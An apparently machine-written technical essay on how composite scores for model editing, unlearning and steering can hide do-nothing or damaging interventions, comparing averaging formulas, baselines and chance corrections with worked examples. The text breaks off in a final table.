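# How composite scores for model editing, unlearning and steering hide failures

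## What editing, unlearning and steering change, and why their results are merged into one score

Model editing, machine unlearning and activation steering each make a targeted change to a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. Editing replaces a fact, unlearning removes the influence of some of the training data, and steering pushes the model's replies towards a topic or a way of behaving. All three are called interventions. Researchers judge an intervention by whether the intended change happened and whether everything else stayed the same, and they often combine the two results into a single number, called a composite score. An intervention can get a respectable composite score even if it changed almost nothing, or if it ruined knowledge it was supposed to leave alone.

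### Three cases

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An edit changes a small part of them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, use the example of a model that gives Watts Humphrey's employer as the Illinois Institute of Technology. The edit should change this answer to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Many editing methods add a correction to the weights in a few layers, calculated to change the answer about Humphrey while preserving the model's answers about a large sample of other facts. For example, if the model also gives Illinois as the place where a man called Mike works, that answer should stay the same.

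The standard test case for unlearning is an invented person. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to make up 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, so that no model could already have been trained on them. One of them, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. The researchers trained models further on all 4,000 pairs, then set the task of removing what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The pairs about those authors form the forget set, and the remaining pairs form the retain set. The crudest removal method reverses training on the forget set, so that each step makes the right answers less likely. Better methods also train normally on the retain set to preserve the other answers.

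Steering changes a model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces and passes to the next as the model processes text. The simplest method that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) test in *AXBENCH* takes a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, averages the activations over texts that express it, and subtracts the average over texts that do not. It then adds a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations at one layer while the model writes. If a user asks for a recipe, the steered model should give one that mentions the bridge. A larger multiple strengthens the effect, and a multiple of zero restores the original model.

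### Efficacy and preservation

Efficacy is how fully the intended change happened, such as whether the edited model names the new employer, the unlearned model no longer gives information about the author, or the steered model mentions the bridge. Preservation is how much everything else stayed the same. Papers on editing call it specificity or locality, and papers on unlearning call it utility.

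A result needs to show both that the method changed its target and that it left everything else intact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used several methods to edit GPT-2 XL so that it would give Pierre Curie's area of work as medicine, and then read what the edited models wrote. After edits by two of the methods, KE and MEND, the model also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist, though nobody had edited the facts about him. The KE model also wrote that Curie "wrote medicine medicine medicine". A tester who asked only for Curie's field would have counted both edits as successes. Testing only preservation is no better, since a method that does nothing passes perfectly. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code base for testing unlearning methods, define the task by two goals,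 removing what the forget set taught the model and keeping the model useful on everything else.

Damage to the rest of what a model knows is uneven, so the preservation score depends heavily on what the testers check. Maini and colleagues test preservation on three groups of questions, each less closely related to the forgotten authors than the last: the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. In one run that removed ten authors, answers about the other invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors deteriorated less, and answers about world facts hardly changed.

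### Three models to compare against

Efficacy and preservation scores mean little until one knows how extreme cases score. The most useful comparison is the unmodified model, run through the same tests, because it shows what a method would score by doing nothing. Some papers report it routinely; *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025), which compares ways to feed data to unlearning methods, uses it as the baseline for both measures. Its scores in published tables often differ from what one would expect of an unchanged model, which is zero for efficacy and full marks for preservation.

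| Test | Efficacy of the unmodified model | Preservation of the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (CounterFact), Meng and colleagues | 22.2% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary factual questions (ZsRE), Liu and colleagues | 38.1% | 38.6% |
| Unlearning, *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Unlearning invented authors, Dorna and colleagues | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Only the bottom row matches the expectation, because Dorna and colleagues scale their measures by the starting model's results. On ZsRE, an unedited model already scores 38% for efficacy, and it scores only 39% for leaving other answers unchanged, although it changed none. An efficacy of 40% on that test is therefore only about two points better than making no edit.

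This comparison is easy for steering because the baseline is the same model with steering strength set to zero. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures every side effect as a change from that baseline. It also includes a random control, a vector built in the usual way but from shuffled labels, which pushes the model in no meaningful direction.

At the other extreme, a model can be so damaged that it answers almost everything with nonsense. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish on all their question sets after only two passes over the forget set. Asked about the literary future of an invented author named Raven Marais, one model ended its answer with "running running running". Such a model does well on a test of forgetting because it no longer gives the right answer. It can also score above zero on a test of ability, since guessing among four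 answer options gets 25%, the chance level. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) therefore subtracts the chance level from remaining ability before multiplying ability by forgetting, so that a model reduced to guessing scores zero.

The last comparison, used for unlearning, is with a model trained on everything except the forget set. Benchmarks call this the retain model, and it is the ideal outcome. Producing one usually takes too much compute. One advantage of invented authors is that leaving a few of them out of a short extra round of training takes little. A model can partly match the correct answers about authors it has never seen. Before Llama-2-7B had seen any of the invented authors, its answers already scored 0.36 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct ones, against 0.98 afterwards. Part of the earlier overlap probably comes from names and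 phrases in the question. Unlearning should therefore aim to match the retain model's test score, which is above zero. The retain model of Dorna and colleagues gets only 0.31 for forgetting, while a method in the same table reaches 0.97, far past the ideal.

### Why authors merge the measures

Ranking methods on a leaderboard requires a single order, which two separate scores can't always provide. If one unlearning method removes more of the targeted knowledge and another preserves more of the rest, neither ranks above the other. Dorna and colleagues compare eight unlearning methods on ten measures, following the ranking procedure of a public contest, which merges the measures into one score.

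Tuning creates the same need on a larger scale. Each of the eight methods gets 27 trials with different settings, which makes 216 candidate models (own calculation). Dorna and colleagues choose the best candidate for each method by a mean of forgetting and utility. Steering has even more candidates. Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths for each of 500 concepts, or 7,000 settings, and keep the strength with the best overall score for each concept. That score combines a language model's ratings of the presence of the concept, the relevance to the instruction and the fluency of the text. Some such rule is hard to avoid, because relevance fell steadily in every method as the strength increased, and there are too many settings to inspect by hand.

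Many authors also expect the composite to catch lopsided results. Maini and colleagues rejected a plain average for their utility figure because they did not want low scores to "get averaged out". They used the harmonic mean, an average that one very low component drags down, and most of the field has done the same. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) justifies the choice by saying that a method then "cannot mask a weak axis by excelling on another". *Cascade* (2026) makes much the same argument for its new single score for forgetting and utility. The practice continues in recent work such as *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026), which reports the OpenUnlearning composite next to the older TOFU measures.

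Maini and colleagues merged nine preservation scores into one but plotted forgetting on a separate axis, and argued that unlearning is best evaluated on the two together. That still looks right for anyone who wants to know what happened to a model, because a point on the plot shows whether forgetting or preservation fell short. However, two separate scores don't give the single ranking that a leaderboard needs.

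### Two failures and two causes

A composite score can hide two things: that the intervention did nothing, or that it broke other knowledge.

In Meng and colleagues' table, a method called Knowledge Neurons had little effect on GPT-2 XL, raising the share of successful edits from 22.2% to 28.7%. Its composite score was 35.6 out of 100, which a reader might take for a modest success. But that score means very little without the unmodified model's 30.5 for comparison. In the same table, a version of MEND made every edit but kept only 5.5% of the neighbouring facts. It scored 14.9, and it is fair that the damaged model ranks below the unmodified one.

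A composite score can hide either failure for two reasons, which need different fixes. Sometimes the formula lets a good result on one measure offset a bad result on another. The bad result is still visible in the table, and a stricter formula or a minimum value would expose it. In other cases a measure is too weak to detect the failure, so all the components look acceptable and no formula can help.

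The formula used to merge scores can change which editing method ranks higher. In tests by Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J, plain fine-tuning succeeded on 100% of the edits and 96.6% of rephrased versions, but it preserved only 10.3% of neighbouring facts and made the model's text far more repetitive. MEND, another editing method, scored 97.4% on the edits, 53.6% on rephrased versions and 53.9% on neighbouring facts. A plain average of the three percentages puts fine-tuning slightly ahead, at 69.0 against 68.3 (own calculation). The harmonic mean that Meng and colleagues report puts MEND well ahead, at 63.2 against 25.5.

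That is a good argument for the harmonic mean, though authors sometimes claim too much for it. *Cascade* wrongly describes it as bounded above by the smaller of its two components. With perfect forgetting and a utility of 0.5, the harmonic mean is 0.67, and in general it can approach twice the smaller value. A high score on one component can therefore still partly offset a low score on the other, to a degree that depends on the formula. *MAAT* (2026) applies three formulas to the same forgetting and retention rates. One baseline with high retention and little forgetting looks competitive for some types of question under two of the formulas, but gets a negative score under the third.

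Weak measures are harder to spot. Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that the specificity score on ZsRE is not very sensitive to damage, because it tests facts on a wide range of subjects while the harm falls mostly on close neighbours of the edited subject. Their own results support this. KE, the method behind "medicine medicine", scored 24.9% for specificity on ZsRE, slightly above the unmodified model's 24.2%. On CounterFact, which tests neighbours, KE scored 30.9%, compared with 78.1% for the unmodified model.

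Four years later, Liu and colleagues found a more extreme case. They checked whether a model's most likely next word-piece after an unrelated question stayed the same after editing. After edits by a method called RLedit on the ZsRE dataset, it stayed the same for 1.65% of questions, yet the usual specificity score fell only from 38.6% to 36.7%. The next-word check overstates damage because it counts harmless rewording as change, and even with MEMIT, a well-regarded method, the word-piece stayed the same for only 46% of questions. But rewording does not explain RLedit's result well. On the other dataset that Liu and colleagues used, the model's score for preferring a neighbour's true answer over the newly inserted one fell from 89.3% to 49.2% after RLedit's edits, which is about chance.

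Using a stricter average does not fix this. On ZsRE, the harmonic mean of RLedit's efficacy, success on rephrased questions and specificity is 53.8, compared with 38.1 for the unmodified model (own calculation). The composite clearly improves because specificity, the only component that could have revealed the problem, changed by two points.

Evaluations of steering often leave out the measure on which a method does badly. *AXBENCH* scores replies on the concept, relevance and fluency, so a steered model could become worse at arithmetic without its score falling. Yang and colleagues added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to misuse, among others. Some recent steering methods beat a plain written instruction on the *AXBENCH* composite, but when the wider set of side effects was counted, none of them was more effective than the instruction without also doing more damage.

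## Calculating what a do-nothing model and a wrecked model would score

Anyone can test a composite formula before running an experiment by putting in the scores of an unmodified model and then those of a wrecked one. The formula should give both a low score. Let e stand for efficacy and p for preservation, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is best. In the simplest case, the unmodified model has e = 0 and p = 1, and the wrecked model has e = 1 and p = 0. Real scores are rarely this extreme. The unedited GPT-2 XL, for instance, passes 22% of the efficacy questions in CounterFact, so it is worth repeating the check with a small score such as 0.1 in place of zero.

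### Six ways to combine two scores

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two scores. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of 1/e and 1/p, which simplifies to 2ep / (e + p). Other options are the smaller of the two scores or their product. A gated score rejects a result if either measure falls below a minimum value, the gate, and otherwise applies one of the other formulas. The gated score in this table requires at least 0.5 on both measures and then takes the harmonic mean.

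| Composite | Formula | Unmodified (e = 0, p = 1) | Unmodified (0.1, 1) | Wrecked (1, 0) | Wrecked (1, 0.1) | Half success (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (e + p) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | √(ep) | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean | 2ep / (e + p) | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | min(e, p) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
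| Product | ep | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gated harmonic mean | as above, if e, p ≥ 0.5 | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected | 0.50 |

The arithmetic mean fails the check. It gives half marks both to doing nothing and to destroying the model. If each component score has a floor of 0.1, both score higher than an intervention that achieved half of its goal and kept half of everything else.

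All the other formulas give zero when the failed measure is exactly zero, and they differ only once it is slightly above zero. The harmonic mean equals the smaller score times 2 × larger / (smaller + larger). That factor is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 2 as the gap between them widens, so the harmonic mean can be almost twice the smaller score. With two measures, the product is the geometric mean squared, so the two always rank methods in the same order, even though the product looks harsher.

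### The case for the harmonic mean

People who compile country rankings have dealt with this problem for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to such rankings produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls it compensation, meaning that a surplus on one measure makes up for a deficit on another. In its example, one imaginary country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, although living conditions in them would be very different. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6, and the first country's harmonic mean is lower still, at 1.31 (own calculation).

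The handbook also calculates that raising a 1 to a 2 would increase the lopsided country's geometric mean by 19%, while raising a 6 to a 7 would increase the balanced country's by only 4%. A developer who tunes an intervention to raise a geometric or harmonic mean likewise has an incentive to improve the worse measure.

But all three means still let a gain on one measure make up for a loss on the other, at different exchange rates. Take an intervention with efficacy e = 0.5 and preservation p = 0.9. Under the arithmetic mean, a one-point gain in efficacy makes up for a one-point loss in preservation. Under the geometric mean, it makes up for a loss of p/e = 1.8 points. The harmonic mean stays the same as long as 1/e + 1/p does, so a developer could let preservation fall by (p/e)², or about 3.2 points, for each point of efficacy gained without lowering the score. The OECD advises against both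 the arithmetic and the geometric mean when no gain on one measure can excuse a loss on another, and the same objection applies to the harmonic mean. The minimum and the gate are the simplest alternatives.

In some fields the harmonic mean has an exact justification. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) compared three imaginary computers on two programs of 100 million operations each.

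| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each program (seconds) | 1 and 1,000 | 10 and 100 | 20 and 20 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed (million operations per second) | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean puts the slowest computer far ahead, and the geometric mean gives it the same score as one that finishes in a ninth of the time. Only the harmonic mean ranks the computers correctly by total time. It always does so when the programs are of equal size, because the harmonic mean of the speeds is then the total number of operations divided by the total time.

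Machine learning took the harmonic mean from document search, largely through van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Evaluation* (1979). The chapter combines precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, with recall, the share of relevant documents that are retrieved. Van Rijsbergen assumed that a user who gives up one point of precision for one more point of recall may refuse to make the same trade again. The harmonic mean fits that assumption, but so does the geometric mean. A stronger argument for the harmonic mean is that it has a plain meaning as a measure of overlap between the relevant and retrieved documents. Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of documents that are both relevant and retrieved, so their harmonic mean is twice that number divided by the number of relevant documents plus the number retrieved.

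Efficacy and preservation have no such connection. They are usually shares of two different sets of questions, with no common numerator, so their harmonic mean is not a share of anything. The remaining argument for it is the practical one Maini and colleagues gave, that it exposes lopsided results. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for protecting a model's abilities during editing, makes the same argument. This is a good reason to prefer the harmonic mean to the arithmetic mean, but it supports the minimum at least as strongly. But the minimum ignores any improvement on the better measure, and with many measures it tends to pick out whichever had the unluckiest sample of questions.

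### Dilution by extra measures

Most composites combine more than two measures, often with more on one side than on the other. Suppose an evaluation has one efficacy measure e and k preservation measures, and that preservation is perfect on all of them. The harmonic mean is then the number of measures divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

(k + 1) / (k + 1/e)

The same unmodified model, with e = 0.1, scores 3/12 = 0.25 with two preservation measures and 9/18 = 0.50 with eight.

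| Preservation measures, all perfect | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The harmonic mean of n scores can approach n times the smallest score, so the claim that it closely follows the weakest measure is roughly right for two measures but badly wrong for nine. If e is exactly zero, the harmonic mean stays at zero however large k is, so anyone who checks only that case will miss the problem. Extra efficacy measures can also dilute a poor preservation score. With two efficacy measures and one preservation measure, a wrecked model with perfect efficacy and p = 0.1 scores 0.25.

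Counting every measure equally is a choice of weights. Van Rijsbergen wrote the harmonic mean with a weight w, as 1 / (w/e + (1 − w)/p). With eight preservation measures and one efficacy measure, counting equally sets w = 1/9, which in his terms describes a user who cares roughly 2.8 times as much about preservation as efficacy (own calculation). Some users may want that, but people who build a nine-part score have usually simply included every test they had.

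Merging all the preservation measures into a single p before combining it with e avoids the dilution. The unmodified model then gets 0.18 however many tests went into p. But if p is an arithmetic mean, it can still hide a failure, because a model that has completely lost one of eight abilities and kept the rest gets a p of 0.88.

### Products of losses, and gates

Some evaluations measure losses, where lower is better. Multiplying losses hides failures that multiplying scores would expose, because one good measure is enough to make the product low. The product (1 − e)(1 − p) is zero whenever either loss is zero, so an unmodified model, which has lost no preservation, gets a perfect zero, and so does a wrecked model with full efficacy. An excellent intervention with 0.9 on both measures gets 0.01, which is worse. Taking the larger of the two losses avoids this, since it gives 1 to the unmodified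 and wrecked models and 0.1 to the excellent intervention.

*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses a product of this kind to choose settings for unlearning methods. Its forgetting loss is large when a statistical test can easily tell the unlearned model's outputs from those of a never-trained model, and its utility loss is the percentage by which utility fell. The unmodified model scores 0.000 in every reported comparison, the same as the never-trained model. To guard against this, the paper adds gates, one of which discards any candidate with a forgetting loss above 12.

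A gate like this helps only if the unmodified model fails it. The unmodified models fail when the task is to forget 10% of the invented authors, with forgetting losses between 20.8 and 27.2. When the task is to forget only 1%, their losses are between 1.8 and 2.9, so they pass with a perfect score. The product is also misleading when utility rises slightly, because the utility loss is then negative. In one of the 1% comparisons, the method with the lowest and so nominally best product, −0.81, had exactly the same forgetting loss as the unmodified model.

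An efficacy gate should therefore be clearly above what the unmodified model scores on the same test, and a preservation gate clearly above what a wrecked model scores. Even with a well-placed gate, chance can decide whether a method close to it passes. Suppose the gate is 0.80 and a method's true preservation rate is also 0.80. On a test of 200 questions, the measured rate will typically be off by about three points in either direction, so the method will fail roughly half the time. Requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above the gate reduces wrongful passes. Among the methods that pass, a high score on one measure can still make up for a low score on another, because the composite formula still ranks them.

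### Chance levels, baselines and zeros

The harmonic mean penalizes a failure heavily only when the failed measure scores close to zero, and on many tests it scores well above that. A wrecked model that guesses among four answer options gets 0.25 for preservation, which combines with perfect efficacy to give a harmonic mean of 0.40. With two options it gets 0.50 for preservation and a composite of 0.67, higher than a real intervention that scores 0.6 on both measures. Efficacy tests can have the same problem, since an unmodified model with an efficacy of 0.3 and a preservation of 1 gets 0.46.

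Kwon and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks after inserting 3,000 facts with a standard editing method. The model scored zero on mathematics and on writing code. On four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense it scored 0.26, 0.48, 0.54 and 0.28, where guessing would score 0.50 on the third and about 0.25 on the others. The harmonic mean of all six is zero, a fair score for this model. Without the mathematics and coding tests, it would have been 0.35, about half of the unedited model's 0.68, and a reader might have concluded that the model kept half of its ability. Subtracting chance levels before averaging those four tests gives 0.04 for the edited model and 0.52 for the unedited one (own calculations).

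To correct for chance, one rescales each preservation measure as

p′ = (p − chance level) / (unmodified model's score − chance level)

so that 0 means guessing and 1 means no change. If a model falls from 0.65 to 0.45 on a test with four options, it has kept 69% of its raw score but only half of its ability above chance. For efficacy the unmodified model supplies the zero:

e′ = (e − unmodified model's score) / (1 − unmodified model's score)

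After rescaling, the 40% efficacy on ZsRE mentioned earlier, where the unedited model gets 38.1%, becomes 0.03 (own calculation). For unlearning, the never-trained model's score should replace the 1 in the denominator. Van Rijsbergen quotes Swets, a signal detection researcher, as saying that a good measure needs "a unit, a true zero, and a maximum value", and rescaling supplies the last two.

Computer scientists have disagreed about whether to rescale measures before or after combining them, and the order matters. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for benchmark results already divided by a reference score, which keeps the ranking the same whatever the reference. Smith replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it does not track total running time, and that one should combine first and rescale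 afterwards.

Suppose an unmodified model scores 0.80 on one preservation test and 0.40 on another, and guessing scores 0 on both. After method A, the model scores 0.58 and 0.29. After method B, it scores 0.40 on both.

| | A, raw | B, raw | A, rescaled first | B, rescaled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | **0.44** | 0.40 | 0.73 | **0.75** |
| Geometric mean | **0.41** | 0.40 | **0.73** | 0.71 |
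| Harmonic mean | 0.39 | **0.40** | **0.73** | 0.67 |

The winner changes under both the arithmetic and the harmonic mean, but in opposite directions. Smith's advice is right for computers because running times add up to a total that somebody waits for, but accuracies on unrelated tests have no such total. For preservation, we want to know how much of each ability the model has kept, so it makes more sense to rescale each test's scores before averaging. Method A kept 73% of each ability, whereas method B left one untouched and halved the other, and the harmonic mean of the rescaled scores reflects this difference.

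Rescaling produces more zeros, and some negative numbers when a model does worse than guessing or its score moves in the wrong direction. A harmonic mean of a negative and a positive number is meaningless, and if e′ = −0.5 and p′ = 0.5, the formula divides by zero. The usual fix is to set negative values to zero for the composite and report the original values beside it. Values above 1 also need a cap, because otherwise an accidental improvement on one test could offset damage on another.

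A harmonic mean that contains a zero is itself zero by convention. Zero is often the right score, but it doesn't distinguish a model that has lost one ability out of six from one that has lost all six. When one test score is near zero, small changes in it also change the composite a lot. The coding test that Kwon and colleagues use has 164 problems. If a model scores 0.5 on five other tests and solves no coding problems, the composite is 0. With one problem solved it is 0.03, and with ten it is 0.23.

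Replacing zeros with a small constant lets the formula always work, but the constant largely determines the score. With eight perfect measures and one zero, the geometric mean is 0.60 if the zero becomes 0.01 and 0.46 if it becomes 0.001. It is better to keep the zero and show which measure caused it.

### The order of averaging, and joint success

So far e and p have been averages over many cases, such as a thousand edits. Suppose half of the edits succeed but destroy related knowledge, scoring (1, 0), and the other half do nothing, scoring (0, 1). Both averages are 0.5, and so is their harmonic mean. But if we compute the harmonic mean for each edit and then average the results, we get 0, because no edit both succeeded and preserved related knowledge. If instead half of the edits work perfectly, scoring (1, 1), and half fail on both counts, scoring (0, 0), both methods give 0.5.

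With the harmonic mean, the geometric mean or the minimum, averaging first gives a figure at least as high as combining first. With the arithmetic mean, the order makes no difference. Authors don't always say which order they used. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz found that papers and software packages compute the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in incompatible ways when they repeat a test on several portions of the data.

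Averaging within a single measure involves a similar choice. Suppose one edit has 90 related questions, all of which the model still answers correctly, and nine other edits have 10 each, all of which it now gets wrong. Pooling the 180 questions gives a preservation score of 0.50, while averaging by edit gives 0.10. Van Rijsbergen discusses the same two options for search queries, under the names micro-evaluation and macro-evaluation, and advises authors who must quote an average to show the distribution behind it.

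When each case is scored as either a success or a failure on both measures, the per-case harmonic mean, geometric mean, minimum and product all equal 1 if both parts succeeded and 0 otherwise. Averaging any one of them across cases gives joint success, the share of cases in which the change happened and the related knowledge remained.

Joint success cannot be calculated from e and p alone, but it must lie between max(0, e + p − 1) and min(e, p). It is lowest when the failures overlap as little as possible. If no case fails on both, a share 1 − e fails on efficacy and a different share 1 − p fails on preservation, which leaves e + p − 1.

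| e | p | Lowest joint success | If failures are independent | Highest joint success | Harmonic mean of e and p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The harmonic mean is never below the smaller score, so it is never below joint success. In the second and last rows it is higher than joint success can be. The limits on joint success are close together when one measure is nearly perfect. As long as e + p is at least 1, the gap between them equals the failure rate of the better measure, so with e = 0.98 a reader can work out joint success to within two points from the published averages. When both scores are middling, the limits are far apart, and a reader needs the results for individual cases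 to determine joint success.

Reporting joint success requires a rule for when the related knowledge in a case counts as having survived. If each edit comes with ten related questions and each answer has an independent 90% chance of surviving, all ten survive in only 35% of cases. Requiring all ten is much harder than requiring eight, so a joint success figure means little without the rule. Joint success also covers only preservation tests that belong to a particular case. A mathematics or coding benchmark gives one score for the whole model after all the edits. That score can't be paired with a single edit, so it needs to be reported separately or given its own pass threshold.

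## Scoring a knowledge edit: success, paraphrases and unrelated facts

Many papers on knowledge editing score their methods on CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 along with an editing method called ROME. CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with a true fact, a false answer to insert in its place, and prompts for checking the result. Meng and colleagues chose false answers that had a low probability under the model before the edit, because earlier tests often used answers that were already fairly probable, which made editing look easier than it is. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) prints an example record in which the edit changes Selma Kurz's place of employment from Vienna to London.

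### The CounterFact measures

After the edit, the tester compares the probabilities of the two answers on three kinds of prompt:

- Efficacy uses the sentence that the editing method itself worked on. The edit passes if London is now likelier than Vienna.
- The paraphrase score makes the same comparison on two rewordings, such as "Selma Kurz took up work in".
- The neighbourhood score uses ten prompts about other subjects for whom the old answer is true, such as "Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked in the city of". Here Vienna has to stay likelier than London.

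The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three percentages. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which presents the editing method MEMIT, uses the same formula under the name Editing Score.

Meng and colleagues put the unedited models in the first row of each block of their results. Without any edit, GPT-2 XL scores 30.5 and GPT-J scores 23.6. GPT-J scores only two points higher after the plain fine-tuning that ruined most neighbouring facts, so two different failures get almost the same score.

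A wrecked model can do much better than that. The neighbourhood prompts compare the same two answers as the edit prompt, with the roles swapped. Imagine a model so damaged that it ignores the question and simply prefers one city to the other. If it prefers the new answer in a share e of the records, it scores e for efficacy, e for paraphrases and 1 − e for neighbours. The harmonic mean is then

3e(1 − e) / (2 − e)

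which is 0.50 when e is one half and peaks at 0.51 (own calculation). A model that knows nothing about anybody can therefore score around 50, well above the 24 to 31 of these unedited models.

The comparison also ignores the size of the gap between the two probabilities. Meng and colleagues report the average gap in a separate column. On GPT-2 XL, the editing method KE passes 84.3% of the efficacy tests, with an average lead of 34 percentage points for the new answer. ROME passes all of them, with an average lead of 98 points.

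The composite also excludes text quality. The paper measures how repetitive the model's writing becomes and how well it fits the new fact, but reports both separately. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME and a constrained form of fine-tuning and found ROME's somewhat less fluent, although the two methods had nearly identical repetition scores.

### Likelier than the old answer, or the top answer

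An edited model may give an answer that is neither the old one nor the new one, so a stricter test requires the new answer to be the most likely of all possible continuations. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) defines efficacy and specificity in both versions, labelled "larger" and "top".

Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, applied both tests to the same edited models, making 1,000 CounterFact edits in each run. One of the methods they tested was ROME, which Meng and colleagues designed to change one fact at a time. After 1,000 edits, ROME had ruined all three models, raising their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from double digits to the thousands or far higher.

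| Model | Composite, unedited ("likelier" test) | Composite after ROME ("likelier" test) | Composite after ROME ("top answer" test) | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 64.0 | 1.0 | 55 and 7,070 |
| GPT-J | 37.3 | 61.0 | 1.0 | 40 and 215,000 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19.7 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 31 and 14,500 |

On the lenient test, each wrecked model scores more than 20 points higher than its unedited version. The scores also exceed the 50 expected from blind preference, because specificity was between 76% and 92%. On GPT-2 XL, specificity was higher than the unedited model's 57%, which wrongly suggests that the damage improved the model's memory of neighbouring facts.

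A less extreme case is running MEMIT on Llama-2 twice in a row, which Baghel and colleagues tried in order to catch edits that had failed the first time. The second pass made the model collapse. Its composite score fell only from 83.7 to 74.7 on the lenient test, but from 50.7 to 9.0 on the strict one.

The strict test can also give partial credit to a failed edit when the answer is several tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Many evaluations use teacher forcing, which means they feed the model the question together with the correct answer and check at each position whether the model's top choice is the next correct token. If the answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the model sees "Massachusetts" before it has to predict "Institute". A model that would have answered "Stanford" could miss the first word, get the other three right from ordinary knowledge of English, and score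 75%. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *The Mirage of Model Editing*, which argues for using a language model to judge whether an edit worked.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, score edits on text the model generates freely. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer appears in the first 50 tokens and the old one doesn't, because an edited model sometimes gives the new answer and then returns to the old one. By this standard, two established methods, MEND and IKE, succeeded on 0 to 1% of 1,000 edits, and the paper leaves them out of its main comparison.

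They also put a sentence in front of each prompt to imitate a conversation. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, success fell from 90.9% without context to 46.4% when that sentence mentioned the old answer. A sentence that mentions the new answer raises success, even for the unedited model. Unedited Llama-3 "passed" 40.1% of the efficacy tests with such a sentence, compared with 1.3% when nothing came before the prompt. So the unedited model needs its own score for every type of prompt.

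Papers often give different tests the same name. The neighbourhood score in Kwon and colleagues requires every token of the true answer to be the top choice under teacher forcing, while Meng and colleagues only require the true answer to beat the false one. Three papers report specificity for MEMIT on CounterFact-type facts with 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models. The figure is 88% when the true answer only has to beat the false one, 46% when all its tokens must be the top choice under teacher forcing, and 23% when the model must write exactly the expected answer. The model versions and numbers of edits differ slightly, but most of the gap must come from the tests. *MuEdit* (2026) calls efficacy "Specificity" and the test on unrelated facts "Locality".

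### Overall scores that use plain averages

Some papers combine their measures with an arithmetic mean. *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies models such as ChatGPT that outsiders can reach only through text. Its editing score gives half a mark if the reply contains the new answer and half if it doesn't contain the old one. On unrelated questions the marking is reversed. A second check of the same kind looks at meaning instead of wording. The retention score measures how closely the rest of the reply matches the original in words and meaning. Each score is an arithmetic mean over edited questions, rephrasings and unrelated questions. The paper reports the two scores separately, but a reader who wants a single figure might average them.

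An unedited model that gives the old answers scores 0 on the edited questions, 0 on their rephrasings and 100 on the unrelated questions, so its editing score is 33. Its replies are unchanged, so retention is close to 100. The average of the two scores is about 67 (own calculation).

| Method | Editing | Retention | Average of the two, CounterFact | Average of the two, ZsRE |
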